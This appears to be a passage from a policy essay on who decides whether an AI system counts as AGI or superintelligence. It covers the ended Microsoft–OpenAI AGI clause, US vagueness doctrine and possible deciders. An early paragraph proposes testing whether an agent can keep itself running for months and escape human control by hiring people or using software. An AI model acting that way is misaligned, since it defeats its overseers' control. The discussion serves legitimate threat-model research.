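Researchers could test biological design tools by giving novices a safe stand-in task, with some using only the design tool and others also using a general model. If the novices without the general model made no progress, narrow tools would matter mainly when experts used them, and an AGI trigger would miss less than the table suggests.

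It is much harder to find out how general a system would have to be to escape human control permanently, since nobody can safely run that experiment. Researchers could still simulate parts of it by giving an agent with known weaknesses the task of keeping itself running for several months and recording which weaknesses stopped it. If the agent could make up for its weaknesses by hiring people or using other software, a threshold that required it to match humans at nearly everything would come too late.

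## Who decides that a system qualifies?

Even a good test for AGI needs someone with the authority to rule that a system has passed it. For nearly seven years, a great deal of money depended on that ruling, because under a clause in its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies changed both the test and who would judge it, then dropped the clause in April 2026.

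### OpenAI's board as judge

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of the deal. OpenAI said the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that would have changed its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. This suited a non-profit that had promised AGI to all of humanity, because it could license its existing technology and keep any AGI it later built.

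OpenAI's contract with Microsoft became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that the contract's definition of AGI is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter. By 2024, OpenAI had explained on its website who would apply the definition: "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Microsoft's licence didn't cover any system that the board had determined to be AGI.

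OpenAI's board could therefore end its largest investor's claim to a new system by finding that the system was AGI, and the definition was loose enough to support an early finding. Fortune thought the company might keep quiet about its progress and then announce AGI suddenly. But the board also had a reason to hold back. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, but OpenAI needed still more, and an investor that had just lost its rights would be unlikely to pay for the next data centre.

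In 2024 Musk asked a court, rather than the board, to decide that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, as Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports. A later complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, added GPT-4o and OpenAI's "next generation" models. In 2026 a federal jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). A verdict on that ground does not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI.

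### A profit test, then a panel

In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had added a financial threshold. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

That test makes more sense as protection for an investor than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' profits, and under the test Microsoft would lose its rights only when a system could earn enough to pay those investors in full. This made it much harder to declare AGI early. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

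The profit threshold was also less objective than it looked, because the reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned. Suppose a model had earned $10 billion in profit and OpenAI forecast another $90 billion over six years. Microsoft could object that competition would force OpenAI to halve its price by the third year. An auditor could check the $10 billion, but someone would still have to decide whose forecast to accept.

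On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. This addressed the objection that OpenAI would be judging its own claim. OpenAI and Microsoft also limited what a verified declaration would change. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

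The revenue share was about 20 percent, according to Reuters. If OpenAI took in $30 billion a year, it would owe $6 billion, and each month the panel deliberated would add $500 million. OpenAI would want the panel to approve its claim quickly, while Microsoft would want it to take its time and reject the claim, so both had a reason to fight over the panel's membership. The announcement named no members and gave no method for choosing them, no standard of proof and no deadline. It also gave the panel no role until OpenAI made a declaration.

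Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. These are easier to check than whether a system is AGI, because Microsoft could work out before a training run whether it would exceed a threshold, without waiting for a panel's decision.

### Dates and a cap instead

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for determining it. OpenAI was then arranging an investment of up to $50 billion from Amazon, and $35 billion of it could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), which cited The Information. GeekWire found two triggers in Amazon's filings, a public offering and a "Mandatory Funding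 Event", whose definition Amazon had redacted. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon would have five business days to pay.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone isn't AGI, but the remark doesn't rule that out, because a deal could pay out when AGI is reached without ending then. If AGI were the milestone, $35 billion for OpenAI could depend on a definition the public can't read.

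The Microsoft clause ended on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion and added that the panel was gone and OpenAI might never have to announce AGI.

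The immediate problem was commercial. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft worried that this would breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would find the company easier to value if a fifth of its revenue didn't depend on a panel's judgment about AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI gains nothing from Microsoft by declaring AGI, and Microsoft would lose no payments if it did.

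### What a contract can teach a legislature

Two rich companies with excellent lawyers had strong reasons to define "AGI" precisely, but they ended up using dates and a cap instead. That is fairly good evidence that the term is a poor trigger for large payments, but weaker evidence about its use in statutes. Neither company made public a formal declaration or panel ruling under the clause, so nobody knows how badly it would have worked. The companies could also agree to drop the clause when it interfered with other business, which a company can't do with a criminal law.

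A ban on superintelligence would also change the developer's incentives. Under the contract, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI, and Microsoft could object if the claim came too early, whereas a developer subject to a ban would lose by admitting that its system qualified. If a legislature copied the 2025 procedure, in which experts wait for the developer to declare, the developer could avoid review by not declaring.

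Reuters compares the clause with two kinds of contract that work better. Catastrophe bonds pay insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Early ones had unclear terms, and one led to a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008. Newer ones tend to use triggers such as wind speed at a particular place. In biotechnology mergers, the buyer often promises an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug by a certain date.

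Wind speed works as a criterion because anyone with an instrument can measure it, and training compute is similar. FDA approval works even though people can argue for years about whether a drug is safe and effective, because one agency has the data, a procedure and the authority to decide. A legislature can therefore attach clear consequences to a vague term if everyone knows whose ruling counts and when it will come.

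### Has AGI already arrived?

Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, according to Reuters. The Microsoft clause was still in force, and a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, but the remark had no apparent effect on the contract. GeekWire reported in February that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was unchanged. The clause no longer existed when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

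Like OpenAI's executives, a group of philosophers and scientists argued in the journal *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. They said that no person is expert in everything, so requiring that of a machine would be unfair. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject claims of this kind because they think high test scores don't show flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize didn't accept even Astra's nearly perfect score on its own games as proof of AGI.

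Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed a world economy growing at 10 percent a year as the real measure of success, Reuters reports. Altman has at times avoided the question. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plan to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" when the time comes, according to The Decoder.

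Most of these people could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, and so could the members of an official panel. Suppose three of five members think, like the group in *Nature*, that broad competence is enough, and two want evidence of flexible learning. The panel finds that a model is AGI by three votes to two. If one of the three were replaced by someone who agrees with Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the panel would reach the opposite finding from the same test results. So if the legislature doesn't choose the standard, whoever appoints the panel will choose it by choosing the members.

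### Ordinary meaning

Executives' claims about AGI could also matter in court as evidence of how people use the word. If a statute defines a term, judges follow the definition. If the definition contains words the statute leaves undefined, such as "human", "most" or "domain", American courts normally give them the ordinary meaning they had when the law passed.

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables under a tariff that taxed vegetables but not fruit. Botanically a tomato is a fruit, but people serve it with dinner and not as dessert, so the Court held that it was a vegetable. Relying on ordinary usage works when speakers agree, as they do about tomatoes, but they don't agree about which humans an AI system has to equal or beat before it counts as matching or exceeding human performance. A prosecutor could quote Brockman to show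 that people in the industry already regard Astra as equal to humans, and the defence could quote ARC Prize in response.

Courts also tend to read criminal laws narrowly. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the defendant had been convicted of moving a stolen aeroplane across state lines, under a law about stolen motor vehicles. The law listed cars, lorries, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. An aeroplane literally fits that description, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because "vehicle" in everyday speech suggested something that moves on land, and people deserve fair warning of what the law forbids.

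A court could similarly read a ban on superintelligence to exclude chatbots that millions of people use at work, even if the wording seemed to cover them. That would soften the worst effect of a careless definition. But a company wouldn't know whether the ban covered its chatbot until after somebody had been charged.

### Fair notice and a prison sentence

If a court can't find a reasonably clear meaning, it can strike the provision down under the vagueness doctrine. A criminal law has to give people fair notice, and it has to give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance that they don't decide for themselves what the offence is. The second requirement matters a great deal for AI because, with a loose enough definition, an administration could prosecute a company it disliked and leave alone a competitor with an equally capable model.

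Courts find vagueness hardest to accept when judges must assess an imagined case, as in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The law in that case lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Supreme Court struck the clause down after years of trying to apply it, but accepted that many laws require juries to judge whether somebody's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

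By that reasoning, some parts of the proposed superintelligence definition are more open to legal challenge than others. One test in the September 3 summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office is whether a system can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That is vague, but jurors would at least be judging a system that exists. They would have to consider hypothetical changes to decide whether someone "can easily" modify a system, and a hypothetical catastrophe to decide whether it could disempower humanity. A defence lawyer would challenge these two clauses first, though a court might still uphold them, especially with expert evidence.

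The bill would create a department that companies could ask what the rules mean, and its criminal penalties require recklessness. Both features would help the prosecution answer a claim that the law is too vague. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in a business regulation, partly because companies can study the rules and ask officials about them. It added that a law is less likely to trap innocent people if it punishes only those who knew what they were doing. But the ordinance in that case carried fines, not 20 years in prison, and recklessness is a weaker safeguard than knowledge. Recklessness also requires ignoring a risk, which an executive cannot do without some way to tell what the risk is.

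### Five possible deciders

A developer, a panel, an agency, a legislature and a court can each decide whether a system qualifies, but at different times. The table assumes that the law defines the class by ability. A threshold based on training compute would be easier for all five to apply.

| Decider | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can forecast, with a stake in the answer | Yes, from its own tests | Yes |
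| Expert panel | Can only assess plans | Yes, if it can examine the model | Yes |
| Agency | Can refuse a permit, but can't yet test the system | Yes, if developers have to submit models | Yes |
| Legislature | Can define a class of systems | Usually too slow for a particular model | Can change the class for the future |
| Court | Rarely | Only if somebody sues in time | Yes, and this is the usual case |

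The developer knows the most about a system and learns it first. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical for cybersecurity shows that a company will sometimes rule against its own interests. But OpenAI wrote the rules itself, so it could have changed the threshold instead. A law can rely on developers to report facts that an outsider could later check, such as the size of a training run. If the law made it a crime to build a superintelligence, it would be unwise to rely on developers to declare that they had built one.

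A panel of experts is better at finding facts than at choosing what a word should mean. It can determine whether a model completes month-long projects, for example, if the statute already makes that the test. Under the proposed superintelligence ban, experts would only advise the new department, and the summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office doesn't include a procedure for deciding whether a particular system is a superintelligence.

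In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar complains that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. A food truck usually needs a permit before it opens, and the inspector checks definite things, such as whether the refrigerator is cold enough. An agency could regulate AI in much the same way if it had a list of definite things to check.

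The European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and how many businesses use the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

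The annex also mentions a model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks, which are typical parts of a form-based definition. But an official only has to weigh these factors and need not find that the model equals a human. Designation also gives fair notice, because the provider knows from that day which duties apply. But much of the evidence exists only after training, so the Commission can seldom designate a model for its abilities before the developer has built it.

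American law has a precedent for attaching criminal penalties to a designation. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a new drug to the list of controlled substances to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. After the required 30 days' notice, anyone who made the drug could go to prison. Congress could let a department list AI systems in the same way. It should grant that power explicitly, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because the reading is reasonable.

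S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, keeps more of the decision in Congress. The Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", but it takes effect only after a joint resolution approving it becomes law, which requires passage by both chambers and normally the President's signature. This guards against an official acting alone to exempt a favoured company or extend the law to every chatbot. It would also be slow. The government changed its export threshold for fast computers six times within ten years in the 1990s, and under this procedure each change would have needed a vote in both chambers.

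The Secretary also wouldn't rule on individual models. The bill requires developers of advanced systems to take part in testing, but it doesn't require the systems to pass. If the tests showed that a model was extremely dangerous, the Secretary could report this to Congress but couldn't use the testing requirement to stop a cooperative developer from releasing it. Congress would have to pass another law to stop the release, and the US Constitution forbids it to use a law to punish a named person or company without a trial.

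Courts have the strongest procedure for hearing both sides, but they need an actual dispute. Musk's complaint had to claim an "actual and justiciable controversy" because federal courts don't answer hypothetical questions. A developer with a vague plan for a model couldn't ask a judge whether the model would count as superintelligence. If it had a detailed plan and faced a credible threat of prosecution, it might be able to ask, but the judge would have to rule on a system that nobody had tested.

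If the work were divided according to these strengths, Congress would set the standard, experts would find the facts, a department would designate systems and courts would review the department's decisions. Starting criminal liability only at designation would largely solve the problem of fair notice. But the first superintelligence would then be legal until an official had examined it, which would defeat much of the ban's purpose for anyone who thinks that merely creating one could be fatal. To act earlier, the department would have to refuse permission for the training run for a reason it could establish in advance, such as the run's size.
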